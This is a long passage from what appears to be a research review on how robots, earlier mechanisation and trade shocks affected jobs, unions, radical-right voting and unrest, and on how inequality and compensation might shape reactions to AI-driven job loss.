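Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* applied the shift-share method to local labour markets in the United States. According to the published estimates, as given by MIT Sloan, each extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The total came to about 400,000 lost jobs. If 1,000 workers live among some 1,600 adults, 0.2 percentage points is roughly three jobs per robot. The areas that later took on the most robots had not been on a different path before 1990, and their exposure to robots was only weakly correlated with their exposure to Chinese imports, so the two shocks are fairly easy to tell apart in the data.

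Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, but Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found no overall job loss from robots across 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. Each robot removed an estimated 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but employment outside manufacturing grew by about two jobs per robot, mostly in services that firms buy from other firms, such as computing, cleaning and security. Both estimates have wide margins of error. The loss in manufacturing was about half the size of the American one, and no comparable growth in services offset the American loss.

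The German losses also fell on different people. Workers already employed in exposed factories became more likely to stay at their plant, often in a new and better-paid role. Firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead and more often chose university over vocational training. Existing workers who had to leave their plant lost earnings and did not easily recover them. Robots therefore created a gap between workers who had started out alike, depending on whether their employer kept them.

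Dauth and colleagues suggest that German employers kept workers partly because dismissing them was expensive, and partly because robots made the plants productive enough to need more people for other tasks. Within Germany, the losses in manufacturing were concentrated where unions were weaker, which is better evidence for the role of institutions than a comparison of two countries that differ in many ways. But Germany also had a car industry with a large export market, an advantage that stronger unions would not have given an American town. The growth in services came from robots in car plants, and Dauth and colleagues suspect that the size of the export market helped, since a firm that can sell more cars abroad gains more from making them cheaply.

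### Works councils and retraining

Workers in any German plant with at least five permanent employees may elect a works council to represent them. The council can veto a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it, and it shares decisions with the employer on matters such as working hours and monitoring. It has no mandate to bargain over wages. About 41 percent of German workers had a works council in 2015, and the share ranged from 9 percent in plants with 5 to 50 employees to 89 percent in plants with more than 500.

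Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied 17,721 production workers in 718 plants. They matched each worker whose plant bought its first robots between 2015 and 2018 with a similar worker in a plant that had none, separately for plants with and without a works council. In plants with a council, robots raised a worker's chance of still being there three years later by about 4 percentage points. In plants without one, robots did not raise that chance, and the chance of having a job anywhere fell by about 1 point, or 3 points for workers aged 55 and over.

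Retraining seems to be part of the explanation. Before the robots were installed, the share of workers in training was about 5 points higher in plants with a council. The gap widened to about 15 points during installation and then returned to 5. Councils also prevented pay cuts for older workers and those in routine manual jobs, which left their wages about 3.5 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Plants with councils still installed robots. They bought better ones, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards.

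Findeisen and colleagues compared plants of similar size in the same industry, but works councils were not randomly assigned, so a plant's culture or management may explain some of the difference. Councils also made no difference to retention where replacement workers were hard to find, since employers there had their own reasons to keep people. Their protection therefore matters most when labour is plentiful, as one would expect it to be if AI displaced many workers at once. Councils also protect only people who already have a job. They did not represent the young Germans whom the factories never hired, and a government that counted only layoffs would hardly have noticed these people.

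### Robots and the radical right

Robots create winners and losers in the same town, so comparing towns can hide much of their political effect. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore measured each voter's exposure, using surveys from 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

To measure each voter's exposure to robots, they estimated which jobs someone of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have held in the early 1990s, before robots spread. They weighted each job by how easily a machine could do it, added up the results, and multiplied the total by the recent growth in the country's stock of robots. They could not use voters' current jobs, because a welder who lost his job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would look barely exposed, and if he were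 unemployed he would have no score at all.

In an invented example, a man who left school early has a 60 percent chance of factory work with an automation score of 0.9 and a 40 percent chance of other work with a score of 0.3, so his expected score is 0.66. A woman with a degree in the same town has a 10 percent chance of the factory work and a 90 percent chance of the other work, so her expected score is 0.36. If the stock of robots grew by 20 percent, multiplying each score by 0.2 gives an exposure of 0.13 for him and 0.07 for her.

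Robot adoption in a country may itself depend on things that affect votes. Firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may also be happier with mainstream parties, and this would hide part of the effect. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the study, addresses this with the same approach used for Chinese imports, taking the average pace of robot adoption in other countries as the instrument.

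According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, a voter at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than a voter at the 25th. Radical-right parties, which combine nationalism with hostility to immigration, averaged only about 5 percent of the vote in the sample, so the effect is large relative to their size. Most exposed people still voted for other parties.

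In Lombardy in 2006, the expected gap between the most and least exposed people was a little over 3 points. In the North region of France in 2002, it was as much as 6.5. The French gap was wider because exposure varied more among people there. Each unit of exposure could have had the same effect in both places, so the difference is not evidence of amplification. However, the 2021 study reports that automation interacted with other sources of radical-right support, among them nativism (the wish to favour the native-born over immigrants) and the feeling of losing status. The attitudes people already held therefore seem to have affected their response. The study does not list income inequality among these conditions.

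Another difficulty is that the exposure score is built from age, sex, education and region, and less educated men might vote for the radical right for reasons unrelated to automation. In the 2019 version, Anelli and colleagues controlled for occupation, basic values and attitudes to gay rights, and the estimate shrank by about a quarter but remained clear. The choice of automation score matters more. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure added 2.8 percentage points to the chance of a radical-right vote with expert-based scores, and 1.3 with scores based on what workers said about new technology.

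Election returns offer the best reassurance because they do not depend on anyone's personal traits. Across 83 elections in 14 countries, a one-standard-deviation rise in a region's exposure to robots added 1.8 percentage points to the radical right's vote share, which averaged 5.7%. Regions can differ in other ways, but the two methods have different weaknesses and show effects in the same direction.

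Mainstream parties on both the left and the right lost voters exposed to automation. In the 2019 version of the study, the pro-trade left and the liberal right lost support, while the protectionist left made no measurable gain. PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right study finds* reports that the 2021 study found a gain for the radical left, but a smaller one than for the radical right.

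Exposure to robots also lowered people's satisfaction with their national government and, by a larger amount, with how democracy worked in their country. Exposed people were less likely to have a permanent contract and less confident that they could influence politics. These results are more directly relevant to governing than votes are, but the changes in satisfaction were small. In the 2019 estimates, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure lowered either measure by at most about 1 percent of its scale. Robots seem to have greatly changed how a small group voted while having little effect on the average citizen's opinion of the political system.

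The main US study, by Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, examines whether robots swung the 2016 presidential election. According to Anelli and colleagues' summary, it found that regions where manufacturers had adopted more robots gave Trump more support. The study covers one election and compares places, so it cannot show whether displaced workers, their neighbours or other residents changed their votes. The election was also so close that, as with Chinese imports, even a weak effect could have swung it.

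### Why the anger turned on trade and foreigners

Some nationalist parties have proposed taxing companies that adopt robots, but their programmes focus far more on imports and immigrants, and voters hurt by machines seem to find that appealing. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that people prefer protection from imports as a response to job losses even when the cause is technology or a fall in demand. *Unions and robots*, a study of American unions by Balcazar, cites Nicole Wu among the scholars who link automation to hostility to globalization.

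Marija Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found that Americans and Europeans who worry about automation are more likely to oppose immigration. In their experiments, participants asked to decide on layoffs at a company proposed dismissing more immigrant workers when the company was installing labour-saving machines than when it was carrying out an unspecified restructuring.

The term "misattributed blame", which researchers often use for this, only partly fits the evidence. Participants in these experiments knew that machines had caused the layoffs, but they wanted foreigners to bear more of the burden. Similarly, someone who asks for tariffs after losing a job to a robot may know what happened and simply think that a tariff is something a government can do. If so, better information about automation would change fewer minds than one might hope.

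Politicians help people connect economic complaints to cultural ones. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* points out that people do not necessarily separate the two, and that it is easy to link crowded housing or underfunded schools to immigration, whatever caused the shortage. Radical-right parties promise to "take back control" from distant forces, which applies equally well to trade, machines and migration. They also celebrate a past in which a man with a steady factory job supported his family.

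Two studies that Anelli and colleagues cite, one by Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda and the other by André van Hoorn, find that workers in jobs at risk of automation are more likely to want the government to reduce inequality. Yet left parties, which promise redistribution, gained little or nothing from these workers. Anelli and colleagues offer several reasons. After the financial crisis, governments had less money, so promises of compensation were harder to believe. Mainstream left and right parties had moved closer together on welfare. Unions, which used to connect factory workers to the left, had also grown weaker.

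In the usual theory of democracy, people who lose from an economic shock vote for help. Many of the people hurt by robots wanted help, but some of them voted for parties whose programmes offered little of it. A shock can therefore increase demand for compensation while reducing the number of legislators willing to fund it. It can also lead to the wrong remedy. American tariffs on Chinese goods brought back hardly any factory jobs, and tariffs are an even less promising response to robots, since a protected factory can buy more robots.

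### How robots weakened unions

Robots may have caused part of the decline of unions. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) tests this in 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Most of these countries publish only a national figure for union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, so the paper estimates regional figures. It uses surveys to estimate the chance that a given type of person belonged to a union, such as a woman in her thirties with a degree who works as a doctor in Paris, and census data to count how many people of each type lived in each region. The estimates closely match official regional records in Norway and Finland.

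Strong unions may push employers to automate, so the study had to separate that effect from the effect of robots on unions. It used worldwide advances in computing, such as falling computer prices, as instruments. These advances made robots more useful in some industries than in others, regardless of what local unions were doing.

A one-standard-deviation rise in a region's exposure to robots lowered union density by about 0.18 percentage points. This is 34.4 percent of a standard deviation, but that standard deviation is only about half a point after removing lasting differences between regions and national changes from year to year. Union density in these countries fell by an average of about 0.38 points a year, or 1.1 points over the three years in which the study measures robot adoption. Robots look like one of several contributors to the decline.

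Agnolin and colleagues found no clear sign that union density fell *within* the industries that bought robots. Density fell because jobs moved between industries. For example, a town with 500 factory workers, 40 percent of them in a union, and 500 service workers, 10 percent of them in a union, has 250 union members, a density of 25 percent. If 100 factory jobs disappear and 100 service jobs replace them, the town has 220 members and a density of 22 percent, although neither industry became less unionised. Robots arrived mainly in large plants that unions had organised long ago. Many of the new jobs were in fields such as logistics, where people often work alone for a contractor that a client can easily replace. In *Robots restructuring and union retreat*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues doubt that union power will recover unless service workers find new ways to organise.

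Weaker unions could affect elections too. In the European data, where union density was about 10 points higher, the radical right's vote share was about 1 point lower and the mainstream left's about 8 points higher. These are correlations, and regions with a long socialist tradition may have both more union members and more left-wing voters. In the United States, Balcazar found that congressional districts with more robots had fewer union members and that their representatives paid less attention to what unions wanted, particularly on compensating people who lose from foreign competition. Agnolin found that fewer candidates in American areas with many robots came from working-class backgrounds.

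Rodrik's formula treats a society's institutions as fixed when the shock arrives. If the shock weakens them, the formula understates the damage. In the earlier example, country A lost 1 point of yearly growth, but it would have lost 2 if the shock had also cut the strength of its institutions from 2 to 1. Unions that are strong when AI begins to spread could lose many of their members to the change they were supposed to negotiate. Robots had only a small effect on European unions, so the evidence gives a reason to expect more harm from a larger shock but does not yet prove it.

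Losing unions and works councils would be a practical problem, as well as a political one, for a government trying to write rules for AI. A ministry that wants employers to retrain their staff can negotiate with a union or a works council, and the union can persuade its members to accept the result. Without either, the ministry would have to deal with thousands of separate employers and unrepresented workers.

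### Robots or lost factory jobs

Some of these effects are specific to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo separated the American job losses from the effects of Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and other information technology, and Dauth and colleagues accounted for trade and computers in Germany. Plants with works councils provided the extra training when robots were introduced. The effect on unions also depended on where robots were installed and where the new jobs appeared. Chinese imports, by contrast, slightly reduced union membership in American manufacturing but raised it in health care and education, according to John Ahlquist and Mitch Downey, because unions were stronger in those sectors.

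The political reaction looks much more general. Anelli and colleagues found that robots raised the radical-right vote even after allowing for globalization, and Colantone told Bocconi University that the losers from globalization and from automation tend to vote in similar ways. People seem to turn to nationalist parties and favor protection because they have lost good industrial work, or the prospect of it, whatever the cause. These studies cannot show whether office workers displaced by AI would react the same way, since office workers have different unions, different politics and often a degree.

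Colantone sees one important difference between trade and automation shocks. Import competition led whole industrial districts to decline, while the firms that buy robots are usually successful, so in principle their profits could pay for redistribution and for rebuilding regional economies. That would make an automation shock easier to govern than a trade shock of the same size, provided the government whose workers lost their jobs can tax the profits. Governments often could when the robots were in a Bavarian car plant, but they may not be able to when a foreign company supplies the AI.

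## Whether prior inequality made the reaction worse and compensation softened it

Economists who study imports and robots have mostly estimated *a*, the average effect of a shock. Rodrik's comparison of countries could not isolate *c*, the extra effect of prior inequality. Comparisons of parishes, towns and regions come closer to isolating it, and some also show how people reacted where they received more help.

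### The Captain Swing riots

In the early nineteenth century, threshing provided up to half of an English farm labourer's winter income. Threshers beat grain with a flail to loosen it from the husks. Horse-powered threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and by 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on machines. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

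*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) located threshing machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them and adding the machines listed in official farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes in England and Wales, the chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes without a recorded threshing machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

That gap could understate the machines' effect if farmers who feared a riot avoided buying them, or overstate it if some other feature of a parish attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with no heavy soil had about twice as many machines and about twice as many riots as parishes with only heavy soil. Soil had no connection with unrest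 before 1830, with spending on poor relief or with the share of people who worked on farms, so it probably affected the riots only through the machines.

By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots. The figure is so high, in a country with 0.3 riots per parish, because most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of them. If the records contain about one machine in nine, the estimate comes to roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine.

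These results concern *a*. To look for amplification, Caprettini and Voth first split the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half, presumably because a labourer who lost his winter work could move to a town and find another job. They then split the parishes by enclosure, the conversion of common land into private fields. Villagers had often kept cows or sheep on the commons, and enclosure left them with only their wages. The link between machines and riots was strong where landowners had enclosed more than the median share of land by 1820, and markedly weaker elsewhere.

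Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive. Within half of the parishes, soil is too weak a predictor of machine locations to serve as an instrument, so the comparisons rest on simple correlations. The enclosure figures also describe whole districts, so parishes in the same district share a value even if only some had lost their commons.

Enclosure is also different from inequality. It probably widened the gap between landowners and labourers, but Caprettini and Voth's explanation concerns what the labourers had lost. If a landlord's rents double while his labourers keep their cows, the parish's Gini coefficient rises, but the labourers can still fall back on the milk. By this explanation, a threshing machine should anger them no more than before. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a shock provokes more unrest among people who have nothing else to live on.

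England's welfare system, the Poor Laws, was under growing strain by 1830. Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to control for discontent with it, so we can learn little from the riots about whether benefits soften a reaction. Caprettini and Voth also point out that a period of institutional reform followed the riots. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck used the same riot data to study the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. So a condition that makes the public reaction more violent does not necessarily make the government's eventual response worse.

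The finding about nearby towns may matter more for AI than the one about enclosure. Devpolicy's *Sow soy and harvest conflict?* (2020) reports a similar pattern in modern Brazil, where the spread of soy farming led to more land occupations, especially in areas that had recently lost industry. Threshing machines took one task from one kind of worker while factories were hiring. AI that did many kinds of work at once would leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move to. Caprettini and Voth note that recent technologies, unlike threshing machines, have spread gradually and affected small groups such as telephone operators, which may be one reason unrest has been rare.

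### Bad harvests and unequal land in Brazil

The closest thing to a direct test of *c* also comes from rural Brazil. The largest 3.5 percent of Brazil's landholdings contain 56 percent of its farmland. Poor families often occupy large estates, about 156 families at a time, hoping the government will expropriate the land and give it to them. In *Occupational Choices*, Hidalgo, Naidu and colleagues (2008) studied 5,299 of these occupations between 1988 and 2004.

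They tested whether a fall in farm income caused more invasions, and whether the effect was larger where a few people owned most of the land. Income and conflict can affect each other, so they used rainfall as an instrument for income. Drought and flooding both reduce harvests, and local politics doesn't affect the weather. To get the product term needed to estimate *c*, they multiplied each municipality's farm income by its land Gini, which measures how unequally people own land.

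The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation fall in farm income at the levels of land inequality found in four Brazilian states.

| State with this level | Land Gini | Extra invasions |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Catarina | 60 | 0.01 |
| São Paulo | 64 | 0.15 |
| Pará | 86 | 0.94 |
| Amazonas | 93 | 1.17 |

Each additional Gini point adds about 0.035 invasions, so *c* is clearly positive. The estimates assume a linear relationship, which implies that a bad harvest would reduce invasions where the Gini is below about 60. That may be just an artifact of the method. When Hidalgo and colleagues dropped the linear assumption, they still found almost no effect in the most equal municipalities and a large one in the most unequal.

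The kind of inequality made a great difference. Neither the income Gini nor the rate of extreme poverty significantly changed the effect of a bad harvest. When Hidalgo and colleagues broke the land distribution into parts, the share of land held by the top tenth of owners did not matter, but the share of people who owned no land did. Their explanation, which is close to Caprettini and Voth's, is that someone with no land has nothing to sell or borrow against when the harvest fails, even if her income in a normal year is above the poverty line.

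If the same holds for AI, a country's income Gini would be a poor guide to how its people will react. The share of households with no savings, house or shares would be a better one. A country where most people earn decent wages could have moderate income inequality and still have many households with nothing else to live on if those wages stopped.

Hidalgo and colleagues call their evidence on inequality suggestive because land ownership, unlike the income shocks caused by rainfall, is not close to random. Unequal municipalities may share some other trait that explains the result. Sugar regions, for instance, may have both concentrated land and poor political institutions inherited from slavery, in which case the institutional view would explain the result just as well as the inequality view does.

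Theory does not settle the direction of the effect either. Very unequal places have fewer and richer landowners, who can more easily agree to pay for armed guards. Hidalgo and colleagues found no sign that this reduces invasions at the highest levels of inequality. Albertus, Brambor and Ceneviva, in *Land Inequality and Rural Unrest*, agree that inequality goes with more one-off invasions, which are hard to repel. But they argue that the relationship depends on the threat landowners face, because concentrated ownership also helps them organise, and a broad, sustained threat gives them a reason to.

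*The Green Revolution is Not Always Bloodless* (2024) finds that in Brazil, too, municipalities with more tractors had more land invasions, and an instrument based on terrain ruggedness supports a causal link. Tractors and unequal landholding each mattered when the other was held fixed, which is evidence on *a* and *b*. The paper does not show whether tractors caused more invasions where land was more unequal.

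Land invasions are a sign of anger, but they also changed policy. Land reform had been minimal for decades, but it tripled under President Fernando Henrique Cardoso, reaching nearly 260,000 families between 1995 and 2002. Hidalgo and colleagues attribute this largely to the invasions. So shocks provoked more conflict in unequal places, and the conflict pushed a reluctant government to act. The struggles were also deadly, and 55 land invaders died in 2003 alone.

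### Few tests in rich democracies

The studies of Chinese imports and industrial robots would be the natural place to repeat the Brazilian test, but none described so far multiplies a region's exposure by its earlier income Gini. They test other prior conditions, such as a county's racial make-up, voters' attitudes to immigrants or the presence of a works council.

The closest substitute is a study of a different shock, austerity (spending cuts and tax rises to reduce a deficit). *Austerity, economic vulnerability, and populism* (Baccini and Sattler, 2024) examines district election results across Western Europe from 1991 onwards. Austerity increased support for populists in districts with many vulnerable workers, meaning those with little education or in manufacturing or routine jobs, and had little effect elsewhere.

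This is amplification, but a more vulnerable place can be less unequal. In a factory town where nearly everyone does routine work for similar pay, vulnerability is high and the Gini is low. A university city of professors and cleaners has a high Gini, but fewer people there do the kinds of work that machines and imports have replaced. Baccini and Sattler's result implies that austerity would help populists more in the factory town, whereas a prediction based on the Gini would be the opposite. Their result doesn't show whether an unequal factory town would react more strongly than an equal one.

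Baccini and Sattler conclude that populists succeed when governments fail to protect people who lose from economic change. Like the institutional view, this emphasizes what the state does. It also suggests that a government can worsen the reaction to a shock by cutting support after the shock has begun, as a country might plausibly do if its tax revenue falls when AI replaces paid work.

### European Union money and the radical right

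Cutting support seems to anger vulnerable voters, so one would expect adding support to calm them. The best evidence comes from the European Union (EU), which spends about a third of its budget on regional development. A region qualifies for the most generous funding if its output per head is below 75 percent of the EU average. *Paying Off Populism* (Gold and Lehr, 2025) mainly compares regions just below this threshold with regions just above it. A region at 74 percent and a region at 76 percent are almost equally poor, but only the first qualifies for the most generous funding. Eligible regions as a group received four to seven times as much per person as the rest.

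Gold and Lehr studied elections to the European Parliament in up to 27 countries. Near the threshold, the funding reduced the vote share of far-right parties by about 2.8 percentage points, or up to a fifth of their support. It had no effect on far-left parties. In surveys, people in the funded regions also trusted democratic institutions more and were less dissatisfied with the EU.

A second comparison uses the EU's 2004 enlargement, which lowered the average because the new members were poorer. As a result, some western regions lost their eligibility without becoming any richer. Suppose the average drops from 100 to 90. A region with an output of 72 moves from 72 percent of the average to 80 percent and loses its funding in the next budget. Far-right parties did better in regions that lost eligibility this way than they would have otherwise. The two methods have different weaknesses but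 give the same result, which makes it fairly convincing.

The funding reduced the radical right's vote share by somewhat more than the 1.8 points that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots added. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different elections and lists of parties, but the funding's effect was about as large as that of the shocks it might have to offset.

Even so, Gold and Lehr did not test whether money softens a *shock*. They found that funded regions vote less for the far right on average, whether or not a factory has just closed there. This resembles *b* in the general equation, the effect of a condition by itself. *Populist Voting*, by Albanese, Barone and de Blasio, comes closer. It compares Italian towns on either side of a border that determined eligibility for EU funds. The towns had suffered equally from the economic shocks behind populism,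 but those on the better-funded side gave populists about 9 percent less support in the 2013 general election. A party that would have won 20 percent of the vote would have won a little over 18. This still does not prove that the money cushioned the shocks, because towns untouched by a shock might have responded to it in the same way.

The findings from Britain are less encouraging. Gold and Lehr cite a comparison of Wales with south-west England by Riccardo Crescenzi and colleagues, which found that EU funds had no average effect on how people voted in the 2016 Brexit referendum. Hostility to the EU was lower, however, where the funds had improved the local job market. *Does Cohesion Policy Reduce EU Discontent and Euroscepticism?* (2020) links the political benefit to whether the investment helps the area and whether people know about it. This may explain the Welsh case, since voters are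 unlikely to reward a government for projects that they do not notice or that do not bring them work.

Thiemo Fetzer found that cuts in public spending also raised the Leave vote in Britain. A worker who lost part of his housing benefit around the time the EU paid for a new road nearby may have noticed the lost benefit more than the road.

### Help for people who lose their jobs

Regional funds pay for roads, training centres and support for firms, so they help places rather than particular people. Welfare states pay individuals, and the evidence on them is mixed. Across countries, populist parties have tended to do worse where governments spend more on social support, especially on income for unemployed people and early retirees. But countries with generous benefits usually have other advantages, such as strong unions.

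The political scientist Jane Gingrich tested this more directly in 2019. She examined three state responses to automation: paying older workers to retire early, spending more on public services, and making it harder to dismiss people. Workers in routine jobs, which machines and software can most easily take over, were more likely than others to vote for the radical right. None of the three policies weakened that tendency, and where governments spent more on services, these workers were even more likely to vote that way.

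Several things could explain that surprising result. Spending may be higher where the decline is worse, making it a response to discontent rather than a cause. Routine workers may also believe the services go to others, such as immigrants or people who do not want a job. Radical-right parties encourage this belief by dividing the public into those who work and those who live off them. Finally, some routine workers gain from automation, such as a bookkeeper whose firm gives her more interesting work once software does the entries, and their votes have little to do with compensation.

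Gingrich's finding and Baccini and Sattler's can both be right. People may take a benefit for granted once it has existed for years and still react angrily when a government cuts it. If so, compensation for AI would, if later governments kept it, do more to prevent a backlash than its initial popularity might suggest, and a scheme that ended after a few years might do harm.

The United States compensates workers who lose their jobs to imports through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme of retraining and income support that groups of workers have to petition for. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* finds that counties with a record of successful petitions had fewer demands for protection against imports than other counties with similar exposure to trade. This held within the steel industry, which demands protection unusually often. Successful petitions also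 gave Democratic candidates a significant electoral advantage.

So compensation can at least partly replace demands for protection. This matters for governing because a legislature that can offer retraining does not have to choose between a harmful tariff and an angry public. However, a successful petition takes some organisation, and counties with active unions may file better petitions and also vote for Democrats for other reasons.

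Kim and Pelc found that when legislators speak badly of the programme, people in their districts become less likely to apply for it and to receive it. They then seem more likely to fall back on disability payments, which do less to get them back to work. Balcazar and Lee argue in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration* (2025) that when officials take a long time to deliver benefits, workers lose trust in the government's ability to help and become less supportive of open trade.

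The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose a law promises a displaced accountant a year of income support, but an agency must first decide whether AI caused her dismissal. Her employer says it merely reorganised the department. If the decision takes ten months, she will have spent her savings or taken a worse job by the time the money comes, and she may well blame the government as much as the company. A benefit for everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, would avoid this delay, though it would cost more.

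Hidalgo and colleagues found that social spending did not soften the reaction in rural Brazil either. After a bad harvest, land invasions rose just as much in municipalities with higher social spending. They suggest that benefits might both reduce a family's need to invade an estate and allow it to camp on one for longer.

### Why money may not replace a job

If work gives people more than pay, a benefit that replaces all their pay will still leave them worse off. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) tests how many people feel this way, using a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, an AI developer where Jacobs works, supported the research.

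The survey rests on the idea that a person will willingly leave a job for a guaranteed income equal to her pay plus the value she places on the job's other benefits, minus the value of any similar benefits she could find elsewhere. Suppose she earns $30,000 a year and would need another $6,000 to make up for losing the purpose and companionship. She will leave for $36,000, or 120 percent of her pay. If AI takes her job and the government gives her 60 percent of her wage, she is $18,000 short of that figure. Raising the benefit to her full wage would leave her $6,000 short.

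Jacobs asked people how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to stop work. Most would stop for an income equal to their pay, but one fifth would keep working even if offered up to 120 percent of it. The share who would keep working was similar among low earners (21 percent), middle earners (18 percent) and high earners (22 percent), and slightly higher among white-collar workers than blue-collar workers.

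Jacobs also sorted people by what they valued most in their work. About a third valued its purpose, 26 percent the pay and benefits, 23 percent the company of others and 17 percent the status. These shares depend partly on how he broke ties. Nearly a third of the people he sorted had given their top score to more than one of the four, and he put anyone who rated pay and another value equally highly into the group for the other value. A different rule would have made the pay group larger, although he reports consistent results without the tie-breaking.

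The differences between the groups were modest. People who worked for purpose wanted a median of 80 percent of their pay to leave, compared with 70 percent for those who worked for money. After Jacobs controlled for income, occupation and other traits, the average gap was about 2 percentage points, or 5 to 6 points when he accounted for those who refused every offer. A government could cover most of that gap with a slightly larger benefit. Money clearly fails only for the fifth who refused every offer, and they are a minority in every income group.

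Unexpectedly, those who valued their job mainly for its status would leave it for the least money, a median of 60 percent of their pay, and over half of them would then start a business or look for another job. Jacobs asked about leaving by choice, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that voters react more to lost standing than to lost income. Someone who gives up a job to start a company keeps his standing, while someone whose employer replaces him with software may feel that his skills no longer matter.

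Other research disagrees about the political effects of that feeling. Kurer's *The declining middle* followed routine workers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland and attributed their support for the populist right to a perceived decline in status, not to actual hardship. *Automation and political realignment* (2025) found no significant turn to authoritarian values among routine workers. Those who lost their jobs became more favourable to redistribution, and status anxiety was mainly associated with left-wing economic views. This fits the research on robots, which found that many at-risk workers wanted more redistribution.

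Jacobs's political findings suggest that both reactions exist, but in different people. Those who worked mainly for pay were the most negative about AI's effect on politics to begin with, the furthest to the left on redistribution, and the keenest to dismantle existing institutions. Among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, however, pessimism about politics rose most steeply in those who valued work for more than pay, who also became more likely to think that the political system is rigged. In principle, money could satisfy the first group but not fully compensate the second.

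This is an association within a single survey. Jacobs did not observe people before and after they lost a job to AI, and general pessimism could make someone both gloomy about politics and inclined to expect the worst from AI. He also measured expectations and opinions, which may not predict how people will vote.

Data from the four countries cannot provide the missing evidence on inequality. Denmark, the most equal of them and the one with the most generous benefits, had the highest job satisfaction and the least fear of losing a job to AI. That fits the inequality view, but it fits the institutional view equally well, because Denmark also combines easy dismissal with retraining and good unemployment pay. Only 19 percent of Danes in the survey worked mainly for pay, compared with 38 percent of Americans. The Indian respondents were mostly graduates in office jobs, so their answers are a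 poor guide to India as a whole.

If people value work for the colleagues and sense of purpose it gives them as well as for the wage, keeping them employed should soften the reaction more than paying them to leave. German works councils kept many factory workers employed when robots arrived. But laws against dismissal have much the same aim, and in Gingrich's comparison they did not weaken the radical right's appeal to workers in routine jobs.

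## Whether inequality lowers trust and divides electorates

Inequality could also weaken a country before AI arrives. If it makes people distrust one another, turns parties against each other or helps elected leaders undermine the courts, an unequal country starts the transition with a handicap, even if the shock hits it no harder than it hits an equal country. In the general equation, this handicap is *b*.

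The evidence on *b* depends heavily on whether researchers compare countries with each other or follow each country over time. Suppose that in 2000 country A has a Gini of 25 and 60 percent of its people trust others, while country B has a Gini of 40 and 30 percent do. Between the two countries, each extra Gini point goes with trust that is 2 percentage points lower. By 2020 A's Gini has risen to 30, yet 60 percent of its people still trust others. The difference in trust between A and B evidently came from something other than inequality, perhaps A's honest civil service, so narrowing B's income gap would not raise trust there to A's level. Statisticians make the comparison over time for many countries at once with country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline so that only departures from it count.

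### Trust in other people

Around 60 percent of people in Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands think most others can be trusted, compared with around 10 percent in Brazil, the Philippines and Turkey. In *All for All*, Rothstein and Uslaner (2006) attribute much of this difference to inequality, which by itself accounts for 39 percent of the variation in social trust across 43 countries. The share rises to 58 percent with another set of inequality figures, covering 32 countries.

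Rothstein and Uslaner argue that people trust strangers when they feel they share a common fate. Where rich and poor use different schools and hospitals, each group trusts only its own members. They think this can become a trap. Universal benefits would reduce inequality and build trust, but voters who feel no common fate with other groups will not support them. These voters prefer benefits for the poor alone, which create resentment and do less to reduce inequality.

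Gangl, Giustozzi and colleagues (2023), in *A New Old Macroeconomics of Social Cohesion*, tested the link between inequality and trust both between countries and within them over time, using answers from about 919,000 people in 32 affluent countries between 1980 and 2019. Between countries, each extra Gini point was associated with about 1.5 points less trust. The American Gini rose by about 8 points over those four decades and trust fell by about 15, so if the pattern between countries also held over time, inequality would account for about 12 of the 15 points. Within countries, however, trust fell no more where inequality had risen further.

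Gangl and colleagues argue that this second result is misleading too, because incomes usually grew in the same years that inequality rose, and prosperity raises trust. Once they allowed for growth, each extra Gini point lowered trust by about half a point, while each doubling of income per head raised it by about 7 points. When they compared people with the same level of education, the loss per Gini point grew to 0.9. By these estimates, rising inequality explains 4 to 7 points of the American fall in trust. By the smaller estimate, growth outweighed the harm from inequality in nearly every country. By the larger one, which leaves out the trust people gain from their own education, economic change lowered trust in 10 of the 15 Western countries with data since the 1980s.

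Inequality also did more harm in richer countries. Gangl and colleagues explain this with an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, who compared a growing economy to a traffic jam in a tunnel. Drivers are pleased at first when the next lane starts to move, because they expect to move soon too, but they become angry if their own lane never does.

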